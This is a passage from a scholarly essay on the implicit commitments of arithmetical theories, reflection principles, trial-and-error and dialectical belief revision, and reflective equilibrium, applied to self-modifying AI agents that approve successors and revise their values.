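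The other is Daniel Isaacson's view that the theorems of PA are the truths we can perceive directly from the concept of natural number. Con(PA) may also be true, but seeing this requires concepts that are higher-order, infinitary or not purely arithmetical. Colclough stresses that someone with this view can still accept Con(PA), but not purely on the basis of accepting PA.

Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, add a more extreme case. Edward Nelson doubted that exponentiation always yields a number, a position that can be formalised in a very weak theory. Adding even uniform reflection for pure logic to this theory would undermine his position. For each number m, logic alone leads from "φ holds of 0, and of x + 1 whenever it holds of x" to φ(m), by repeating one inference m times. With some work to keep the proofs short, the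 weak theory can show that such a proof exists for every m. Reflection then lets it conclude from the same premises that φ holds of every number, which is induction. So a person who trusted only that logic never leads from truths to falsehoods would end up with all of PA, if uniform reflection were the right way to express that trust.

Brauer replies that the finitist doesn't recognise any description of PRA as a description of what she accepts. She can see that each principle is justified when she considers it, but she lacks the general concept of function she would need to survey them all. Brauer's version of the thesis applies only to agents that recognise such a description. The finitist does not, so she is not a counterexample to the claim that recognition brings endorsement.

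This defence of the thesis works less well against Isaacson, since PA's axioms are easy to describe and recognise. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view undermines the general thesis, and defends a slightly weaker one that would still cover agents like us. But Isaacson justifies PA by appeal to Richard Dedekind's conception of the numbers, which determines their structure completely, while PA's first-order axioms have nonstandard models. An agent that accepts PA because it has Dedekind's conception therefore seems to have grounds for more than PA. Isaacson's follower can answer that getting beyond PA takes higher-order concepts, but she then has to explain why those concepts were available when she justified the axioms.

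### The semantic core

Nicolai and Piazza try to keep both the thesis and the examples. They argue that accepting any arithmetical theory S brings a fixed set of commitments, the semantic core, which includes the usual clauses for truth and the claim that all the axioms of S are true. The claim about the axioms has to be added separately because, for a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as PA, the truth clauses alone can't prove it.

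The core leaves out induction for formulas containing the word "true". For any particular length, such as ten lines, an agent with the core for PA can show that all theorems with proofs of at most that length are true. But without that induction, it can't conclude that all theorems are true. Colclough reports a theorem by Graham Leigh confirming that the core proves no arithmetical sentences that PA doesn't already prove.

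The agent's other commitments depend on why it accepted S. Feferman, who developed the reflective closure, would extend induction to formulas containing a truth predicate and so derive reflection principles. A follower of Isaacson can decline that extension and stop at Peano arithmetic (PA).

The core gives the thesis a reading that is hard to object to, but it offers little help to an agent choosing a successor. Such an agent needs to know that its successor's theorems about programs are true, and the core proves exactly what PA proves about programs. The disagreement is now over whether the agent should extend induction to statements involving truth. Nicolai and Piazza count this as a mathematical step and not part of the meaning of "true", and they cite Hartry Field's remark that induction rests on the fact that every number has only finitely many predecessors. But if the agent accepts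 induction for that reason, the reason applies to any property the agent understands, including truth.

### An entitlement to take the step

Feferman held that someone who accepts a theory *ought* to accept its reflection principles. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) says he thinks this is false, but he defends a weaker claim for consistency: someone who knows a theory can come to know that the theory is consistent without having to justify this. He describes how this could happen to a mathematician who believes PA and has never thought about its consistency.

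1. She notices that she accepts any induction axiom put in front of her because of its form. By thinking through her other axioms and rules in the same way, she concludes that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
2. She realises that if she ever derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to it would collapse. She can now either weaken that commitment or come to believe that PA is consistent.
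3. She works out how to code proofs as numbers, and so comes to believe the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

She never proves that PA is consistent. Horsten argues that she is still entitled to believe it because she was already relying on it, had no reason to think it false, and was justified in believing PA. The last condition rules out someone who follows a guru's teachings just because the guru seems holy. That follower may also reflect and conclude that the guru is reliable, but has no right to that conclusion. An agent whose designers installed its principles could be in either position. It can't tell which by reflecting, because the steps look the same to the agent in both cases.

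Horsten doesn't think it irrational to accept principles without accepting their soundness. A finitist, for example, can reject the inductive argument at step 1 because it isn't a finitist proof. She might still guess from experience that she reasons exactly like a PRA machine, and could then become entitled to believe that PRA is consistent, but she isn't obliged to make that guess. An agent that can read its own code would find the guess much easier to make.

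After step 2, however, Horsten thinks it irrational to keep believing every axiom without reservation while remaining agnostic about consistency. In his view, the mathematician would be giving each axiom probability 1 while treating a scenario in which PA fails as possible. The laws of probability alone don't show that certainty about the axioms and agnosticism about consistency conflict in this way. A logical inductor over PA has coherent limiting probabilities that make every axiom certain, but not Con(PA). In the scenarios where Con(PA) is false, all of PA's axioms still hold. Horsten's mathematician can't think of a contradiction this way, because she means one that somebody could actually derive. His argument therefore depends on the same understanding of finite proof as Brauer's.

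Horsten claims this result only for consistency, not for uniform or global reflection. Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai (2021), in *Hypatia's silence*, go further. They hold that someone who accepts a justified theory is entitled to accept a reflection principle for it, and that the resulting stronger theory is itself justified, so the process can repeat. An agent that wants to keep reflecting needs the stronger theory to be justified. If the step produced only an entitled belief, and only justified theories could start the process, the agent would have to stop after one round.

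Cezary Cieśliński approaches the problem by axiomatising which sentences are believable. Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, compare this with approaches based on truth and argue that their formal results favour believability. They also find that it falls short of one of its aims, to support the view that truth is an epistemically lightweight notion. They stay neutral on whether accepting a theory obliges an agent to accept more or merely entitles it to. This difference is crucial for a specification, because an entitlement doesn't determine what the agent will accept.

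### Using a theory without believing it

An agent could try to avoid the issue by using PA only as an instrument. Horsten describes someone who, on reaching step 2, decides to keep using PA unless a contradiction turns up. Some mathematicians he knows feel this way about ZFC. Their work looks the same as before, but they no longer accept the theory without reservation.

In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) study William Reinhardt's proposal to treat the truth theory KF as an instrument. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, accepting a theory instrumentally brings nontrivial commitments, though weaker ones than full acceptance does.

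Suppose an agent uses PA only to establish claims such as "this program never deletes the log", and takes no view on whether the axioms are true. It still relies on those claims being right, and PA proves no false claims of that form exactly when PA is consistent. So even this instrumental use of PA depends on Con(PA), though the agent need not be certain of it. The agent can act on a proof because it thinks a contradiction unlikely, much as an engineer uses a simulation that has worked so far.

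### From theorems to actions

The implicit commitment thesis is about theories, so applying it to standards of action extends it. The closest link between the two in this literature is Horsten's notion of acceptance, which has a practical side. Someone who accepts a theory is willing, for instance, to build a bridge from a design that relies on its theorems. The corresponding question is whether an agent that endorses a rule of action must approve of everything the rule permits.

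I don't think accepting principles generally commits an agent to their soundness. A surgeon may endorse the rule "operate whenever this test is positive" while knowing that one patient in fifty will have an unnecessary operation. One such operation doesn't show that the rule is bad, whereas a false theorem shows that at least one of a theory's axioms is false. Permissions also don't combine as theorems do. An agent may approve of a rule that permits spending the whole budget on either of two projects, and of each option it permits, without approving of doing both.

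The thesis is more convincing when an agent endorses a rule because of what the rule guarantees in every case. If the suggester-verifier agent endorses its rule because the rule never does worse than the default in expectation, the agent is relying on its theory to be right about every comparison with the default. An agent that endorses the rule because it has usually worked well is committed only to the rule's reliability.

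Even with a guarantee, the agent may not need the general claim when it acts alone. It can approve each action once it has the proof, just as someone can accept each induction axiom when asked, so it loses little by declining the reflection step. Delegating is harder because the agent can't approve a successor's future proofs one at a time. This is the Löbian obstacle again, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes for an AI whose successor trusts the same amount of mathematics.

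### What would settle it

People who accept PA may accept Con(PA) for other reasons, such as knowing Gentzen's proof or accepting set theory. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, defends PA + Con(PA) over PA with the negation of Con(PA) on theoretical grounds, using criteria such as how well a theory fits into the hierarchy that mathematicians already use. Because people can accept Con(PA) for reasons like these, counting how many who accept PA also accept Con(PA) wouldn't help much to show that Con(PA) is implicit in PA.

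Colclough, in *Implicit commitments of theories of arithmetic*, argues that current accounts leave two gaps, concerning what implicit commitments consist of mathematically and what epistemological force they have. Progress on the mathematical gap requires deciding whether to accept Invariance, because the argument from re-axiomatisation fails if commitments depend on which axioms an agent adopted and why. It would also help to know what the agent means by "number". If the agent means anything that satisfies PA's axioms, it can consistently leave Con(PA) open. If it means something reached from 0 in finitely many steps, and it understands "true", it already has grounds for the induction that proves Con(PA), and it fails to use them if it declines that induction.

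It is hard to tell which of these a person means, but a program's designers can at least write down whether it may extend induction to new predicates such as "true". They would still have to decide whether reflection is obligatory or merely permitted. If it is obligatory, the base theory and the standard of reflection together determine whether Con(PA) belongs to the commitment set. If it is merely permitted, two agents can start with the same principles, make no mistakes and end up with different commitments, so a specification has to include which permitted steps the agent will take.

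## Does reflection only add principles, or also remove them?

A reflection step, whether obligatory or optional, only adds a principle, but an agent that corrects its mistakes must also withdraw some. A list of everything such an agent has ever accepted would include the mistakes, so it describes the agent's commitments poorly. A better candidate is the agent's lasting principles, which are those it accepts permanently from some stage onward.

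Suppose an agent accepts "program e never halts" for every program e until it sees e halt. At stage s, it has run each of the first s programs for s steps. If a program halts after 1,000 steps, the agent accepts a false sentence about it for a while, then withdraws the sentence for good. The agent never withdraws a true sentence, so it changes its mind about each sentence at most once, and its lasting principles are exactly the true sentences of this form. A few lines of code therefore specify this set, but no program can list its members, just as no program can list all the true Π1 sentences.

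The agent can tell when a withdrawal is final, because a program that has halted stays halted. But no method can certify every acceptance that will last, since it would also list the programs that never halt. At every stage, infinitely many of the sentences the agent accepts are false. An outsider with a copy of the code can't do any better just by running it.

This agent accepts Con(PA) without a reflection step, because Con(PA) amounts to the claim that a search for a contradiction in PA never halts. It would also accept that an inconsistent theory is consistent, until a search found a contradiction.

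### Answers that settle in the limit

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied procedures of this kind, called trial-and-error procedures, in 1965. Such a procedure gives a finite series of answers to a yes-or-no question, and the last one is correct. *contradiction-free vs consistent*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, describes the drawback that there may be no way to tell when the procedure has given its last answer.

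More precisely, a program computes a value g(x, t), either 0 or 1, for each question x and time t. For every x, the value changes only finitely many times as t grows, settling on 1 if x belongs to the set and on 0 if it doesn't. Logicians call a set with such a program Δ⁰₂. In the halting example, g(x, t) is 1 if program x hasn't halted within t steps and 0 if it has.

In *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, Godziszewski argues that these are exactly the sets we can know about. Mathematicians already rely on a procedure that can change its answer once. To find out whether a sentence is a theorem, they start with "no" and switch to "yes" if they find a proof. Godziszewski sees no reason to accept this procedure but reject one that switches from "yes" to "no", or one that switches several times before settling.

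A self-modifying agent has a reason to treat a proof differently from a procedure that can revise its answer. A proof makes the "yes" final, and anyone can check it. If the agent relies on the procedure to establish that a program "never deletes the log" before installing it, the agent has to act on a "yes" that may still change, because the procedure has shown only that the program hasn't deleted the log so far.

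### What incompleteness still forbids

Robert Jeroslow applied the same idea to whole theories in 1975. In an experimental logic, a program decides whether the agent accepts a given justification for a given sentence at a given time. A sentence is recurring if the agent accepts it at infinitely many times, even if the justifications differ. It is stable if, from some time on, the agent always accepts the same justification for it. The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable. Godziszewski shows that the convergent logics produce exactly the Δ⁰₂ sets.

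*Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (1977) leaves out the justifications and counts a sentence as stable if the agent accepts it at all but finitely many times. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose an agent always believes that its backup is intact, but keeps having to replace its reason for believing this because each one turns out to be bad. The belief is stable even though no justification for it lasts. This can't happen in a convergent logic, where the stable sentences are the same as the lasting principles.

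Jeroslow proved that every consistent convergent logic that contains PA and is closed under deduction leaves out some true Π1 sentence.

1. It would then contain every true Σ2 sentence, which states that some number n makes a Π1 sentence true. The Π1 sentence for that n is in the logic, and the Σ2 sentence follows from it.
2. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "the agent accepts G only finitely often".
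3. If G is stable, then "G is stable" is a true Σ2 sentence, so the logic contains it. It implies that the agent accepts G infinitely often, so the logic also contains the negation of G and is inconsistent.
4. If G isn't stable, then by convergence the agent accepts G only finitely often. This is also a true Σ2 sentence, so the logic contains it and therefore contains G. But then G is stable after all.

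The theorem doesn't apply to the agent in the halting example because the agent never draws conclusions from its opinions. Suppose it also reasons in PA. There is a short proof in PA that a program which counts to a trillion will halt, but the agent hasn't yet seen it halt, so it also accepts that the program never will. Its opinions contradict each other until it withdraws the second claim. Longer programs cause the same problem, so contradictions recur forever, each involving a different program.

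The stable sentences of this agent are the consequences of PA and all the true Π1 sentences. They are consistent if PA is sound, but the logic doesn't converge. Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, use the same set of sentences to show that Jeroslow's theorem needs its assumption about complexity. With better bookkeeping, the agent could eliminate the recurring contradictions. But if all its opinions settle and it keeps PA, deduction and consistency, it must miss some true Π1 sentence.

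### Dialectical systems

Roberto Magari proposed a more detailed model of revision in the 1970s, to describe how a mathematician or a whole community develops a theory by trial and error. A dialectical system has a fixed list of proposals and a program that gradually derives their consequences. At each stage, the agent does one of two things:

- If it hasn't found a contradiction, it accepts the next proposal on the list.
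- If it has, it finds the shortest initial part of its list that leads to a contradiction and drops the last proposal in that part. It then goes through all the later proposals again, because it may have dropped some of them only for conflicting with the one it has just given up.

The agent only has to respond to contradictions it has found, not decide whether its beliefs are consistent. The standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, treats deciding consistency as a single step. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, point out that no program can do this in general for theories that contain enough arithmetic.

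The agent can drop the first proposal at most once. It can drop the second once while it holds the first and once more after giving the first up. In general, the agent drops the nth proposal at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ times, so it eventually stops changing its mind about each one. The proposals that survive are its lasting principles, which *Trial and Error Mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) calls the system's final theses.

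The order in which an agent considers principles affects which ones it keeps. Suppose an agent that reasons in PA first proposes "PA is inconsistent" and then Con(PA). If PA is consistent, the agent never finds a contradiction in the first proposal, so it keeps that one and drops Con(PA). An agent that considers them in the opposite order keeps Con(PA). Both agents settle on consistent principles, but the first falsely believes that PA is inconsistent.

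No order avoids every mistake of this kind. Amidei and colleagues show that if a consistent system follows the rules of classical logic, its final theses are complete, meaning that they contain every sentence or its negation. If they also include PA, Jeroslow's theorem implies that some true sentence "program p never halts" is missing. Its negation must then be included, so the agent ends up permanently accepting the false claim that p halts. No observation will refute this claim, because no finite run of p rules out its halting later.

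Newer versions of the model let the agent repair a proposal. In Andrews and San Mauro's example, an agent that meets the counterexample 2 can replace "all prime numbers are odd" with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd". In a p-dialectical system, the agent replaces every proposal that fails. In a q-dialectical system, it replaces a proposal after a counterexample and drops it after a contradiction.

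Repair also creates a risk that some of the agent's opinions never settle. Suppose the agent proposes "every request gets an answer within n seconds" and raises n by 1 after each counterexample. If the delays have no upper limit, it will keep replacing this proposal forever. Each replacement makes it reconsider everything later on the list, so none of those opinions settles either. No program can decide in general whether a given system has this problem. Even when all the opinions settle, the number of changes may exceed any limit a program could calculate in advance.

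Andrews and San Mauro prove that q-dialectical systems can end up with some sets of beliefs that no p-dialectical system can. Earlier work had shown that p-dialectical systems can do more than Magari's original ones. Their result settles a question that Amidei and colleagues had left open, and it means that replacing principles can't always achieve what dropping them can. It doesn't mean that the more flexible agent's beliefs are more accurate.

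### An agent that can prove its lasting principles consistent

Suppose an agent proposes the axioms of PA one at a time and derives consequences using only logic. It keeps an axiom only if that axiom is consistent with the ones it already holds, which is nearly how Feferman's 1960 description picks out the axioms of PA. The argument given for that description also shows that PA proves the axioms the agent keeps are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, the agent keeps them all, so its lasting principles prove their own consistency.

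Feferman's description is a fair account of an agent that sometimes gives up axioms, though it seemed contrived for one that never does. Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply because no finite computation can confirm, in general, that a principle will last. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså 2017) examines what this notion of proof contributes to the debate about whether a mechanical mind could know its own consistency.

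The agent can thus recognise the program that fixes its lasting principles and endorse them as consistent. But like Feferman's consistency proof, this guarantee would hold even if PA were inconsistent, so it helps the agent little in approving a successor. The agent needs to know whether the conclusion its successor acts on today is true, but it learns only that the conclusions the successor never withdraws will be consistent.

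### Beliefs that later updates can't refute

A belief can also last because the agent's own behaviour protects it. In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic use the self-reference in Kleene's recursion theorem to construct two kinds of belief that survive every update.

The first is a self-confirming explanation. Suppose that what happens next depends partly on which explanation the agent accepts. Some explanation then correctly predicts what will happen if the agent accepts it. For example, an agent might give a search routine very little time if it expects the routine to fail, and plenty if it expects success. Either expectation then comes true, and whichever one the agent starts with will last. (There is a catch when the explanations are programs. If the world always did the opposite of what the agent predicted, the self-confirming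 program would run for ever without making a prediction.)

The second construction is about a process with a hidden state. On input a, the process moves from state x to a new state x′ and produces an output b. Pavlovic and Pavlovic show that each state x has an explanation E(x) such that running E(x) on input a gives

(E(x′), b).

The explanation predicts both the output b and the explanation that the agent will hold next. The agent can compare b with what it observes, but it may have no direct access to the next state x′. If it doesn't, it can check the predicted state only against its own next explanation, and the two always match.

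Suppose an agent believes that an intruder alters its files and restores them just before each inspection. It predicts that the next inspection will find nothing wrong, and when that happens, it concludes that the intruder has restored the files again. The belief is testable, because finding an altered file would count against it. But if there is no intruder and the files are fine, every inspection will be consistent with the belief. Surviving every update is therefore evidence for a belief only if the updates would have exposed it if it were false.

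Pavlovic and Pavlovic also suggest that automated learners are likely to converge on beliefs like these. They prove only that such beliefs exist, and say they have tested the constructions only on toy examples. A learner that preferred simpler explanations might well give up the intruder, but it would need a principle for doing so.

### Reflective equilibrium

Dialectical systems settle conflicts by a fixed order of priority. Philosophers usually describe a more flexible process, in which we revise general principles and particular judgments in light of each other. Nelson Goodman proposed that we amend a rule of inference if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied this method to principles of justice and called the state in which principles and judgments agree reflective equilibrium. He held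 that "even the judgments we take provisionally as fixed points are liable to revision". In the wide version of the method, background theories and any other relevant beliefs can be revised too.

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun have developed a computational model of this process. A much smaller example shows how much the end point can depend on the start. An agent judges three cases of deleting a file acceptable and two unacceptable, and holds all five judgments equally firmly. It adopts the simple rule that fits most of them, "deleting a file is always acceptable", and gives up the other two judgments. A second agent initially disagrees with the first about only one case, so it judges two acceptable and three unacceptable, and adopts the rule "deleting a file is never acceptable". Both agents are now in equilibrium, and they disagree about all five cases.

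Firm judgments can limit this effect. If the first agent refuses to accept deleting the log, it can amend its rule to "always acceptable, except for the log" and give up only one judgment.

The process doesn't always reach an equilibrium. It must stop if there are finitely many combinations of rules and judgments and every change improves some fixed measure of fit, because the agent can then never return to an earlier combination. Without such a measure, it can cycle. Suppose a rule permits an action that the agent judges wrong, and the agent changes both at once. The rule now forbids an action that the agent judges acceptable, and changing both again restores the original conflict.

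Critics complain that reflective equilibrium mostly preserves whatever people already think. Stephen Stich called its use in epistemology "cultural chauvinism". Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects instead that the method needs a separate justification in each field. It works for grammar because a language is a tool for communication, so its rules can't conflict too often with what its speakers find correct. It suits Rawls's project because political institutions collapse if citizens find them unreasonable. But physicists developing quantum electrodynamics had no reason to care whether the theory agreed with anyone's intuitions.

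On this account, an agent can learn very little from equilibrium about whether a program halts, since halting doesn't depend on what the agent finds reasonable. Logic is a mixed case. Millgram argues that reasoners need rules of inference that make sense to them, but adds that even rules in perfect equilibrium may lead to false conclusions.

Millgram suggests that when an agent's views all fit together, it should treat this equilibrium as a signal to look for problems by trying out some outside views, perhaps tentatively. He takes the idea of outside criticism from Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji, who argue that a trusted critic can unsettle a position that no internal argument could. But he objects that they show only that such criticism changes people's views, not that the changes are legitimate. For example, couples often adopt each other's opinions and return to their own after they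 separate. An agent that followed Millgram's suggestion would never treat an equilibrium as final, and its lasting principles would be those that survived every later disruption.

### Unchanged values or a stable way of changing them

If an agent may revise its principles, "value stability" could mean that its values stay the same or that it always revises them by the same procedure.

There are two arguments for keeping an agent's values unchanged. An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to keep its utility function, and an outsider can check whether it has done so by comparing two files. If only the agent's reflection procedure stays fixed, the same check would show only that the procedure hasn't changed. It wouldn't show which rules the agent has adopted, since the two agents in the file-deletion example use the same procedure and end up with opposite rules. An untrusted suggester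 could exploit this by choosing which cases the agent considers first.

The case for a stable procedure is that the initial values may be wrong. An agent that perfectly preserves its values also preserves its designers' mistakes. Some values require the agent to examine them. Millgram cites Nietzsche's example of people so well trained in intellectual honesty that they start to question whether honesty is valuable. An agent that valued intellectual honesty but refused to ask this question would be acting against that value to preserve it.

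One compromise is a fixed utility function that refers to the result of the procedure, such as "act on the principles that this procedure will eventually settle on". The agent can then revise its judgments about which actions rank highest without changing the function. It would have a reason to keep learning and to protect the procedure from interference. But it would still have to act before knowing which of its current principles will last.

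A useful specification has to include more than the fact that the procedure is stable, because any program that changes its values follows a fixed procedure, namely the program itself. It also has to include details such as what evidence can justify a change, which principles the agent may never withdraw, and how often it may revise the others. If the agent may revise a principle at most three times, an outsider who sees the third revision knows that it is final, but it may still be wrong. In the halting example, a limit of one change does no harm, because the observation that makes the agent withdraw a sentence also proves that the sentence is false. A designer who wants a similar limit on value changes would need equally conclusive evidence about values.
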